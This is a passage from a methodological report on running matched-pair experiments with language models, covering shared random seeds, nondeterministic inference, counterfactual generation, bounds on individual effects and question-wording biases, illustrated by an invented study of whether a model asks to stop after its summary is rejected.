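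The experimenter can avoid this by computing a new seed for each answer from the pair's number and the question's name. A hash function can compute it by turning a text such as "pair 7, question about stopping" into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Both sessions of pair 7 then begin their last answer at the start of the same random sequence, however much they wrote earlier. The experimenter must send each question as a separate request, using software that accepts a seed with each one. The two sessions' draws can still fall out of alignment within an answer, so the reply about stopping should begin with "continue" or "stop".

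The paper's advice on labels also applies here. A label must be specific enough to tell different events apart. If all three questions in pair 7 used the label "pair 7", each answer would start with the same noise, which would link the answers within a session much as a shared seed linked Ali's benchmark questions. A label must also leave out anything the treated outcome can change, such as the number of tokens so far or the rating the model has just given.

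Labelling is harder when agents use tools. After a rejection, an agent might run an extra search to check its work, and its fourth tool call would then correspond to the third in the comparison session. The experimenter could label calls by purpose rather than by number, for example "first search after the message", but would still have to decide which calls count as the same event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* treats this choice as unavoidable and gives the example of a patient who sees a different health worker at the same hour in each of two scenarios. The random number can reasonably be assigned to the appointment or to the pair of people, but the two choices define different counterfactuals. An event that occurs in only one scenario has no counterpart, however it is labelled.

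New seeds make the two sessions' random draws match again, but the sessions still contain different text. In the example with keen and weary descriptions, the new seeds reduce the variance from 0.46 with unrelated draws to 0.26. Getting it back to 0.16 would also require identical descriptions. The experimenter could put the same scripted description in both sessions, but this would block any part of the effect that works through what the model says about its task.

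### Rounding errors on a busy server

On most servers, the same text and the same noise can produce different tokens, although this report has so far assumed otherwise. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause to how servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A computer that kept only three digits would round 1,230 + 23.4 to 1,250. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

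The order of additions depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several cores to keep them busy, whereas in a large batch each core can do a whole sum alone. A user's results therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers blamed the varying results on the processor's parallel cores, which might finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

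To measure the effect, the laboratory sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The software makes no random draws at temperature 0, so no seed could have prevented this. With sampling, a rounding error can change which token is chosen when the two leading tokens have almost the same sum of log probability and random noise.

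The laboratory then replaced the routines that add up numbers with *batch-invariant* ones, which add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers became identical. The new routines were slower, though. A test with 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved one.

Later that month, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built these routines into it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests in which each prompt ran in 50 trials with varying batches. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode slowed the two fastest versions by about 34% on average.

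SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request and computes Gumbel noise from it with a hash function, so the same input and seed give the same token even at temperatures above 0. A matched pair that uses a new seed for each answer needs this. At its release, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and it needed further work for models split across more than two processors. The mode also requires access to the model's weights. A third more computing time hardly matters for 24 short sessions, but for agents that run for hours, it might be better to use that time to run more pairs.

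With batch-invariant routines, rerunning the same session gives the same output. The routines don't stop two answers from diverging when the message changes the probabilities, or keep the random draws aligned when one answer is longer than the other.

### What providers promise

Experimenters who rent access to a model have to rely on the provider's settings. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a model given a fixed seed makes "a best effort" to repeat its response, without guaranteeing it. Microsoft's *reproducible output* describes a similar seed feature, in preview, for OpenAI models on Azure. Microsoft adds that responses generally become less repeatable when a request allows more tokens, as expected if each token is another chance for two responses to diverge.

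OpenAI's guidance on seeds has changed. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, from November 2023, told developers to expect mostly identical outputs if the seed, settings and system fingerprint all matched. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the combination of weights and server configuration behind a response, and OpenAI expected to change that configuration a few times a year. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user later reported that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated, which usually means that a setting is discouraged and may be removed. A forum post is weak evidence of company policy, but OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* does warn that support for parameters can differ between models. An experimenter should check whether the exact model supports seeds shortly before running the experiment.

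A seed's effect also depends on the software that uses it. Schmalbach, a software consultant, points out that providers may use different random number generators, sampling rules and ways of dividing text into tokens, so seed 42 at one company is unrelated to seed 42 at another.

A short test shows whether a seed has any effect. The experimenter sends one request 20 times with the same seed and 20 times with different seeds, using the temperature and answer length planned for the experiment. If the answers vary as much in the first group as in the second, the provider is ignoring the seed or the computation is too noisy for the seed to help. The experimenter should then plan for independent sessions, which means about 35 pairs instead of 12 in the one-token example. If the provider reports a fingerprint, the experimenter can also decide in advance to rerun any pair whose two sessions have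 different fingerprints.

### How far identical agents drift apart

Long sessions with tools give small differences more time to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents vary when nothing in the set-up changes. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which an agent must repair a program and automated tests check the result. They tested three models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and read files) and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations 10 times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 sessions.

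Within each combination, the best and worst of the 10 runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved. Results on individual problems varied much more than these totals show, because a lucky success on one problem offsets an unlucky failure on another. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on average with one scaffold at temperature 1. In five attempts it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so five identical attempts would typically include both a success and a failure on about 37% of problems. An experimenter who told the agent of a rejection before one attempt and an acceptance before another would see many discordant pairs on those problems even if the message had no effect.

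Setting the temperature to 0 left the scores varying about as much as before, and more in some combinations. It also changed what the researchers were measuring. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, while a second model, Devstral-2, performed about equally well at both settings.

Bjarnason and his co-authors also looked for the first token at which two runs on the same problem differed. For DeepSWE-preview on the second scaffold, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. The early split at temperature 1 is expected because the runs were independent and were not designed to share random draws. The split at temperature 0 is more informative because sampling cannot explain it.

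In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the Paginator class of Django, a web framework. Both runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning before the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The runs diverged before the first tool call, so differences in the tools' output cannot have caused the split.

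### Starting both sessions from a saved state

Starting both sessions from one saved summary guarantees that they match up to the branch point, here the reviewer's message, but does nothing to keep them matched after it.

A model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it does not have to process the text again. If the experimenter sends the same saved text to the server twice, the server may compute this cache twice. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the order of additions can depend on how the server splits up a long text and how much of it is already in the cache. The two sessions could therefore start with slightly different cached numbers even though the text is the same.

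Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, plan to copy the cache as well. They want to know how the language of an answer affects its length, speed, energy use and correctness. A model will work through a problem and stop before writing any of the answer. The software will save the text and the cache, record a digital fingerprint of each and make eight exact copies. Each copy will then receive a short code that selects one of eight languages. The codes will all have the same form, and the copies will run in random order. No copy may alter another or the original.

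All of this will happen at temperature 0, and each model must first produce byte-identical output in repeated runs. As a secondary check, Zhu and Wang also plan to resend the saved text in new requests, keeping these results separate from the main ones. They claim that the copies are identical only up to the language code, since the code itself changes the cache. The work is a protocol with no model results, so it does not show how many models would pass the repeat test or how much the copying would improve precision.

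Copying the cache requires control of the software that runs the model and memory for each saved state. Each saved state is also only one sample of what the model might have written. If all 12 pairs started from one summary, the experiment would estimate the effect of rejection for that summary only. Saving a different summary for each pair avoids this limitation and requires few extra resources.

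### Repeat pairs

A repeat pair is two sessions with the same seed and the same message. If their responses differ, the message cannot be the reason. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this check can matter. The researchers had language-model agents play Werewolf, a game in which seven players discuss who among them is secretly a werewolf and vote to eliminate a suspect. They rewrote one player's messages in simpler, richer, blunter or more polite language without changing the content and tested whether the other players voted differently.

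The researchers first played 30 games and saved each one at the start of every day. They then replayed the days with and without rewriting. All replays of a day reused the same stored model responses up to the first rewritten speech, and the model generated new responses from there on. The researchers ran the replay without rewriting twice for each combination of player and day, because the model could give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The two experiments took 4,335 replays and cost about $195.

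When the researchers changed a player's range of vocabulary and sentence structure, the results for the other players' votes were as follows:

| Replay | Votes that differed from the original game | Difference from the untreated replay |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 14.2% | |
| Simpler language | 16.3% | +2.1 points |
| Richer language | 16.0% | +1.8 points |

About one vote in six changed in replays with simpler language, but nearly as many changed in the untreated replays, where nobody rewrote anything. Without the untreated replays, all of these changes could have been mistaken for an effect of simpler language. The remaining differences of about 2 percentage points are compatible with no effect. In the politeness experiment, 16.0% of votes changed without rewriting, and the rewritten versions were within 1.4 percentage points of that. The players' ratings of one another's reliability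 moved by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale in the untreated replays, and rewriting added at most 0.01. No effect on votes or night-time actions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Counting changed votes can still miss a real effect, because the count ignores direction. Suppose a player is equally likely to vote for either of two suspects, and a rewritten speech raises the probability of a vote for the first to 0.70. A replay without the rewrite differs from the original vote half the time. A replay with the rewrite differs 30% of the time when the original vote was for the first suspect and 70% of the time when it was for the second, which also averages to half. The two rates are equal even though the speech raised the first suspect's probability by 20 percentage points. Only 14% of votes changed in the untreated replays, so most of the real votes were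 probably less evenly balanced than in this example, and the count works better for lopsided votes.

The invented experiment has the same weakness. Let *q* be the probability of stopping after an acceptance and *p* the probability after a rejection. If the draws in the two sessions are unrelated, a treated pair is discordant with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). A repeat pair is discordant with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) after acceptances and 2*p*(1 − *p*) after rejections. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the treated rate leaves

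*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)²

With *p* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.30, this is 0.04, although the average effect is 0.20. The gap between the treated and repeat rates can also be too large:

| Situation | Repeat pairs that differ | Treated pairs that differ | Gap | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation, one-token answer | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 20 points |
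| Unrelated draws in every pair | 46% | 50% | 4 points | 20 points |
| Exact computation, link lost after the message | 0% | 50% | 50 points | 20 points |
| As above, but the message does not affect stopping (*p* = *q* = 0.30) | 0% | 42% | 42 points | 0 points |

In the last two rows, the computation is exact, so repeat pairs agree perfectly. In the treated pairs, the different message makes both the texts and the random draws diverge, and luck produces most or all of the discordant pairs. In the last row, as with the placebo vaccine, the treatment leaves the probability of stopping unchanged, but the answers still differ in 42 pairs out of 100. Pairs that differ only in a harmless rewording of the message can reveal this effect of luck, but repeat pairs can't, because nothing in them differs.

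Calculating the average effect requires the direction of each difference. In the third row, 35 pairs in 100 show more stopping after a rejection and 15 show less, which gives the correct 20 points. In the fourth row, 21 show more and 21 show less, which gives zero.

The repeat rate is still useful for judging the seed. If the model asks to stop in 30% of sessions after an acceptance, two runs of the same session with unrelated draws would differ 42% of the time. A measured rate near 42% means the seed has no effect, and a rate near zero means the computation is repeatable. Running every session in the invented experiment twice would take 48 sessions instead of 24. Repeating only the sessions with an acceptance would take 36, but it would miss any extra instability after a rejection.

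## What one pair can show

Suppose that in pair 7 of the invented experiment, the model asked to stop after the reviewer rejected its summary but asked to continue after the reviewer accepted it, so the pair is discordant. We need a separate argument to conclude that the rejection changed this particular session, and that the model would have carried on if the reviewer had accepted its summary, because this is a claim about one session rather than an average.

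### The argument for a single session

The argument has three premises:

1. The computation is exact, so the same text and the same noise always produce the same answer.
2. Both sessions used the same noise.
3. The sessions differed only in the reviewer's message.

If all three are true, the answer is a fixed function of the text and the noise. The noise was the same, so the change in the text must have produced the change in the answer. The reasoning is valid, but each premise needs checking.

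Repeating pair 7 with the same seed tests the first premise. That premise may well be false on an ordinary shared server, and if it is, the server's other users could have caused the discordance.

The second premise requires more than a shared seed, because the random draws can become misaligned when the texts differ in length. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) therefore save the state of the random number generator at each token of the first run and restore it at the same position in the second.

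The third premise is true because the experimenter wrote both messages, but it doesn't show which feature of the change mattered. Chatzi and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 8B write a short story about a captain. Captain Lyra finds the Golden Isle, but it fades away when she touches its treasure, and by the end she has lost her crew and her family. The researchers then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and generated the rest with the same noise. The new story matched the old one until the captain sighted the island, when Maeve wished for her lost love and he returned. Removing the word "trusty" or renaming the ship also changed the story.

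In that run, the captain's name determined whether the story ended sadly or happily. Establishing that the model tends to give captains called Maeve happier endings would take many stories with each name. Pair 7 has the same limitation. Switching "accepted" to "rejected" changed the answer, but a harmless change of wording might have done so too. To check, the experimenter can replay the session with the same noise and a message such as "The reviewer has accepted your summary". If the model now asks to stop, pair 7 is little evidence that rejection itself had an effect.

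### What the model would have said

Even if all three premises hold, researchers disagree about what "would have" means for a model that samples its answers. Chatzi and colleagues hold that a counterfactual answer requires both the changed text and a sampler that behaves exactly as it did the first time. In their example, a model answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we replaced "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue with fresh random draws, the rest of the answer could change for reasons unrelated to the new word.

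Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) take the same position in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association is about patterns in data, intervention is about what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a case that is already over. Running 1,000 sessions with each message answers a question about intervention, but the question about pair 7 is counterfactual. Both groups stress that the model's probabilities are not enough to answer it, because two samplers can follow the same probabilities and still lead to different counterfactual answers.

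Suppose the software in the one-token experiment uses inverse transform sampling and the draw in pair 7 is 0.42. If "stop" comes first on the line, the pair is discordant, as before. If "continue" comes first, its stretch runs from 0 to 0.50 after the rejection and from 0 to 0.70 after the acceptance, so the model continues in both sessions. With the same weights, probabilities and seed, whether pair 7 is discordant depends on the order in which the software lists the two words.

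Ravfogel and colleagues deal with this by choosing Gumbel-max. They justify the choice with a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option gets a fixed score plus its own random noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. They show that only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities when there are more than two options and each option's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. They acknowledge that adopting Thurstone's model is an appeal to precedent, and that other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability.

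They also show how to proceed when nobody saved the noise. The observed text rules out some values of the noise, so the experimenter can sample from the remaining values and use them to generate the counterfactual text. In the one-token experiment with "stop" first, a session that stopped after a rejection must have had a draw below 0.50. Three fifths of those draws are below 0.30 and would also have given "stop" after an acceptance, so the session had a 60% chance of stopping anyway and a 40% chance of continuing. Gumbel-max gives the same figures when there are only two answers. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this method always raises the probability of the token the model produced, here from 30% to 60%.

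Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then generated counterfactual versions of 500 continuations of ordinary Wikipedia sentences. An edit that affected only the Louvre should have left nearly all of them unchanged, but the typical distance between the original and counterfactual texts was about 10–15%, on a scale where 0 means identical. As with the captain's name, a change that should be irrelevant can alter particular outputs.

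### The case for simply running the model again

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the simpler view that we can find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt by running it on that prompt. Each run gives one possible counterfactual answer, and many runs give the probabilities of the different answers. On this view, what the model actually did makes no difference, so the session that stopped after a rejection would have had a 70% chance of continuing after an acceptance, the same as any other session.

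He argues formally that an observed run is evidence only about how the model behaves on the text it received. Every token depends on all the text before it, so once the prompt changes, every later token depends on text that did not occur in the original run. The model's ordinary probabilities therefore apply to those tokens.

Beckers also argues that the sampler is an implementation detail. Suppose a program uses the time of day as its seed. If the exact random numbers matter, the answer to "What would the model have said to another prompt?" may depend on when the program runs. People who ask about a model's behaviour do not usually mean to ask about that. Programming-language researchers likewise usually define a random program by its probabilities, without reference to how a computer produces the random numbers.

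Beckers adds that the Gumbel-max method introduces its own bias. In one example with three possible outcomes, the model's probabilities under the new prompt are 0.40, 0 and 0.60, and counterfactual stability excludes none of the outcomes. Gumbel-max nevertheless gives 0.35, 0 and 0.65. Beckers accepts that a bias towards similar answers can be useful, for instance in reducing the number of samples needed to compare models. But the bias also makes it harder to find small changes to a prompt that greatly change the output. His own method also works with any commercial model, though he says that convenience alone would not justify it.

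The best reply is that an experimenter who runs matched pairs can recover the noise, which Beckers considers impossible in practice. His reason is that a language model keeps no record of the steps in its computation, but an experimenter who controls the software can save the seed, which stays the same from Tuesday to Wednesday. Beckers agrees that a model at temperature 0 is a plain function of its prompt, and that if the noise in a sampled run were known, the counterfactual answer would be fully determined. The experimenter can therefore replay session 7 with the other message and see what happens. If the model continues, it makes little sense to say that this program, with this seed, had only a 70% chance of continuing.

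Beckers's view also has an odd consequence. Suppose moving a comma in the message leaves the probability of stopping at exactly 0.30. On his account, a session that stopped would have had a 70% chance of continuing if the comma had been moved, but no chance if it had stayed put.

The reply works for a claim about one program with one seed, but the dispute is partly about whether such claims matter. As Beckers says, they are useful only for that exact implementation. People who use the model later will have other seeds and often other samplers, and they will want to know how often the model asks to stop after each kind of message. We can use fresh runs to estimate that, and the saved seed to answer the narrower question about pair 7.

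### How many sessions the message affects

An experimenter with many pairs might want to report the share of sessions in which the rejection changed the answer. The rates of 0.50 and 0.30 do not determine this share, because it also depends on the coupling:

| Coupling | Stop only after rejection | Stop only after acceptance | Discordant pairs | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise, stable sampler | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
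| Independent noise | 35% | 15% | 50% | 20 points |
| Shared noise, "stop" at opposite ends of the line | 50% | 30% | 80% | 20 points |

The model's behaviour after each message is the same in all three rows. The experimenter could report that the message mattered in a fifth, half or four fifths of sessions just by changing the software that draws the tokens.

These figures cover the whole possible range. Let *p* be the rate of stopping after a rejection, *q* the rate after an acceptance, and *j* the share of pairs in which both sessions stop. This share cannot be larger than *p* or *q*. It also cannot be so small that the share of pairs with at least one stop, *p* + *q* − *j*, exceeds 1. Therefore

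max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) shows that they are the tightest possible on individual effects when the treatment and the outcome each have two values. The share of discordant pairs is *p* + *q* − 2*j*, so it lies between the difference between the two rates and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q* (here, between 20% and 80%).

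The lower limit holds under every coupling, so at least 20% of pairs stop only after the rejection. An experimenter who has established an average effect of 20 points already knows this about individual sessions. Likewise, at least 40% of the sessions that stop after a rejection would have continued after an acceptance, whichever coupling defines "would have".

Medical researchers use the same bounds to estimate how many patients a treatment helps or harms. According to *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), random assignment does not narrow the bounds, because it gives no information about how a patient's two potential responses are related. The true number equals the lower limit only if the treatment never changes the outcome in one of the two directions, which the paper describes as an extreme case. For a one-token answer from a language model, shared noise and a stable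 sampler produce this case by design. The experimenter can choose how the model's two potential responses are related, whereas medical researchers usually treat that relationship in patients as an unknown fact.

We can't tell from an average effect of zero how many individuals a treatment affects. *What's the Harm?* (2022) argues that a change with no average effect may still harm a sizeable group, and *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* makes the same point about benefits and harms that cancel out. If the model stops 30% of the time after either message, anywhere from 0% to 60% of pairs could be discordant, meaning that the model stops after one message but not the other.

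*What's the Harm?* tightens the bounds by using what researchers know about each person before treatment. In the invented experiment, we can use the source text in the same way. In the earlier example, when the text is dull, the model stops with probability 0.70 after a rejection and 0.50 after an acceptance. When the text is pleasant, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10. At most 80% of pairs with a dull text can therefore be discordant, and at most 40% of pairs with a pleasant one. If half the texts are dull and half are pleasant, the upper limit for all pairs falls from 80% to 60%, and the lower limit remains 20%.

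Chatzi and colleagues' test for bias shows the same difficulty with real output. They had Llama 3 8B generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex while reusing the noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Comparing the two groups' original median incomes would have missed this because they were equal. However, the number of people whose income changed depends partly on the Gumbel-max sampler, unlike the average change over many seeds.

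### Win-rates and rankings

The coupling can even change which model ranks highest. Evaluators often ask a judge which of two models' answers to the same prompt is better. A model's win-rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues consider prompts with only two possible answers, one of which the judge prefers. Suppose a weaker model gives the preferred answer with probability *a* and a stronger one with probability *b*. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins with probability *b* − *a*. With independent noise, the weaker model wins with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and the stronger one with probability *b*(1 − *a*).

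For two models and one prompt, the stronger model wins more often in both cases. With three models and two prompts, the ranking can change. In the following example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, each win-rate is an average over both prompts and both opponents:

| Model | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Win-rate, independent noise | Win-rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
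| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 (third) | 0.0525 (first) |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.15675 (second) | 0.0225 (third) |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.16225 (first) | 0.0300 (second) |

Model 1 moves from last place to first. These values are exact, so collecting more answers would not resolve the disagreement. The rankings disagree because a win-rate doesn't distinguish a loss from a tie. Against model 2, model 1 wins 15.4% of comparisons and loses 14.4% with independent noise, and wins 5% and loses 4% with shared noise. Its lead is one percentage point both times, the same as the gap between their average probabilities of giving the preferred answer, 0.70 and 0.69. When there are only two possible answers, subtracting losses from wins removes the effect of the coupling.

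Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a similar change with real models. They compared six Llama models on 500 questions, using 10 seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. With independent noise, the 8-billion-weight model and a lightly compressed version of it had average win-rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. These were statistically indistinguishable, so the two models shared first place. With shared noise, the figures were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model ranked first alone. They suggest that ties explain part of the change, since ties between these two models rose by 24% with shared noise.

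Counting the pairs that rose and fell can also mislead when the outcome is a rating. Suppose the model rates the session 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability after either message, so the message has no effect. A coupling could pair a 5 after acceptance with a 4 after rejection, a 6 with a 5, and a 4 with a 6. Rejection would appear to lower the rating in two thirds of pairs and raise it in one third, a net fall in one third of pairs. The average difference would correctly be zero, because each fall is one point and each rise is two.

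### Uses for a single pair

If repeated runs confirm that the computation is exact and the noise is the same, pair 7 proves that the model's wish to stop can depend on the reviewer's verdict. To let others check this, the experimenter should publish the weights, the software version, the sampling settings, the seed and both full texts.

A pair can also illustrate a result that rests on many sessions. Readers may understand an average effect of 20 points better if they can see two conversations side by side. The experimenter should explain how they chose the pair, because a striking pair is easy to find. If the message had no effect, the model stopped 30% of the time and the draws were independent, there would still be a 94% chance that in at least one of 12 pairs, the model stopped in the conversation with the rejection but not in the other.

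Finally, one pair can suggest what to test next. Suppose the two sessions of pair 7 first diverge when the model describes its task, and only the session with the rejection includes the words "I did my best". The experimenter could save the text just before and just after those words and continue each version 50 times with new seeds. If the model asks to stop much more often when the text includes the phrase, then a request to stop became more likely at that point in the session. If the rates are similar, the phrase was probably incidental.

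## Fixing the wording and the question order

Both sessions in a matched pair contain the same questions, in the same words and the same order. If the wording of the last question encourages the model to stop, it does so in both sessions, so the wording alone cannot explain a difference between them. If an experimenter instead asked "Do you want to stop?" after rejections and "Do you want another task?" after acceptances, the wording alone could explain a difference.

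The subtraction cancels the influence of the wording completely only if that influence is equally large after both messages. Often it isn't, because a probability cannot go above 1 or below 0. In the invented experiment, the model asks to stop with probability 0.30 after an acceptance and 0.50 after a rejection. The odds of stopping, which are the probability of stopping divided by the probability of continuing, are 0.43 and 1, so a rejection multiplies them by 2.33. Assume that it does so under every wording, and that a change in the last question can make the odds ten times higher or lower after either message:

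| Wording of the last question | Stop after acceptance | Stop after rejection | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.50 | 20 points |
| Encourages stopping | 0.81 | 0.91 | 10 points |
| Encourages continuing | 0.04 | 0.09 | 5 points |

Each of the three effects is correct for its own wording, and the same is true of question order. An experimenter who uses one wording and one order measures the effect of rejection on the answer to that question in that position, and needs further evidence to claim a broader effect.

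### How far the form of a question can move an answer

A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". If it doesn't, it may be favouring a particular word, a position in the list of options, or agreement with whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes by reversing the question, reversing the printed order of the options and, in further trials, replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning.

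Huang's basic measure is the rate at which a model backs a course of action when "yes" means backing it, minus the rate when "no" means backing it. A consistent model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the last option. Listing "no" first reverses only the position bias, which gives −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49.

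GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08 on the same measure and would have passed an ordinary check. But with neutral labels and everything else balanced, it favoured agreeing with the question by 0.42. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" cannot reveal this preference, because "yes" means agreement in either order.

No single correction for a bias towards "yes" or "no" would work for every model, because the direction of the bias varies with the model and the wording. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), models leaned towards "no" on every plain question, but the direction changed in 19 of 48 cases when the question contained a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question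 Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, report that many models say "yes" more often when the question invites agreement, and that replacing a word with its opposite is especially likely to produce inconsistent answers.

Huang also found that the form of the question mattered most on dilemmas where the model was undecided and hardly at all where its view was firm. A model that asks to stop in 30% to 50% of sessions is fairly undecided, so the form of the question could affect the results of the invented experiment.

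One remedy is to offer no options. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two separate judge models, from different families, classify the replies. The judges agreed on 99.3% of them, and the decisions correlated at 0.87 with ratings that each model had given on a separate graded scale. In the invented experiment, the last question could be "What would you like to do next?", and a second model could classify the reply without seeing the reviewer's message. The question's wording could still affect the reply, but the model would have no listed options to favour.

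### Earlier answers in the context

In the full version of the invented experiment, the model describes its task and rates the session out of 10 before it says whether it would like to stop. Those earlier answers are still in the text, so a model that has just written "3" may ask to stop because stopping fits a low rating. This influence of an earlier question and its answer on a later answer is called carry-over.

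Carry-over can account for the whole effect. Suppose the model asks to stop with probability 0.60 if it gave a low rating and 0.20 if it gave a high one, whatever the reviewer said. Suppose also that it gives a low rating 75% of the time after a rejection and 25% of the time after an acceptance. Then

stop after rejection = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

stop after acceptance = 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30

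The average effect is again 20 points, and the rejection does cause it, but only through the rating. If the experimenter had never asked for a rating, the rejection might have had much less effect on stopping, or none.

If the same rating is written into both sessions as if the model had given it, any remaining difference in stopping cannot be due to different ratings. This is a better check than keeping only the pairs in which both sessions gave the same rating. Rejection changes the ratings, so those pairs would be an unusual selection, much like the pairs in which the model protested.

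Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, show how much earlier answers can matter. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. In one condition, each question had its own prompt. In another, the model could see its own earlier answers. In a third, it rated all the outcomes together. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, went through all three. The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount of money raised to some power, and these powers imply the following:

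| What the model sees | Fitted power | Effect of a tenfold larger sum on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome alone | about 0.16–0.20 | multiplied by about 1.5 |
| One outcome and its own earlier answers | about 0.34–0.56 | multiplied by 2.2 to 3.6 |
| All outcomes together | about 0.87–0.98 | multiplied by 7.4 to 9.5 |

Even the direction of a comparison could change. Kimi K2.5 rated a £1 gain 3.1 points more intensely than a £1 loss when the prompt showed each outcome alone, but 1.4 points less intensely when it showed all the outcomes together. The conditions also differed in prompt length and, for the joint ratings, in answer format, so comparison with other outcomes may not explain the whole change. Experimenters should still not expect a question asked alone to get the same answer at the end of a questionnaire.

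### A separate branch for each question

The experimenter can remove carry-over between answers by saving each session just after the reviewer's message, making three copies and asking a different question in each. The 24 sessions in the invented experiment would then produce 72 short continuations. The model would write the same number of answers as before, although it might have to process the saved text again for each copy.

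With separate branches, the rating cannot cause a difference in stopping, because the model gives no rating beforehand. But the experimenter gets less information than a single conversation would give about whether the model asks to stop in the same sessions that it rates poorly. The rating and the request to stop come from two different continuations, each with its own chance events.

A branch shows what the model answers when the question comes straight after the message, while a full sequence shows what it answers in the middle of an interview. Running both measures the carry-over from earlier questions. If rejection raised stopping by 20 points in the sequence and by 8 in a branch, the earlier questions would account for the other 12.

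### Counterbalancing the order

An experimenter who needs the full sequence can vary the order of the questions from pair to pair, which is called counterbalancing. In half the pairs, the rating comes before the question about stopping, and in the other half it comes after. Both sessions in a pair use the same order, because otherwise the effect of the order would become part of the difference between them. Randomly assigning an order to each session would average this effect out over many pairs, but it would add noise to each pair.

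Counterbalancing lets the experimenter average an effect over two question orders instead of measuring it in one, and compare the results from each order, but it does not remove carry-over.

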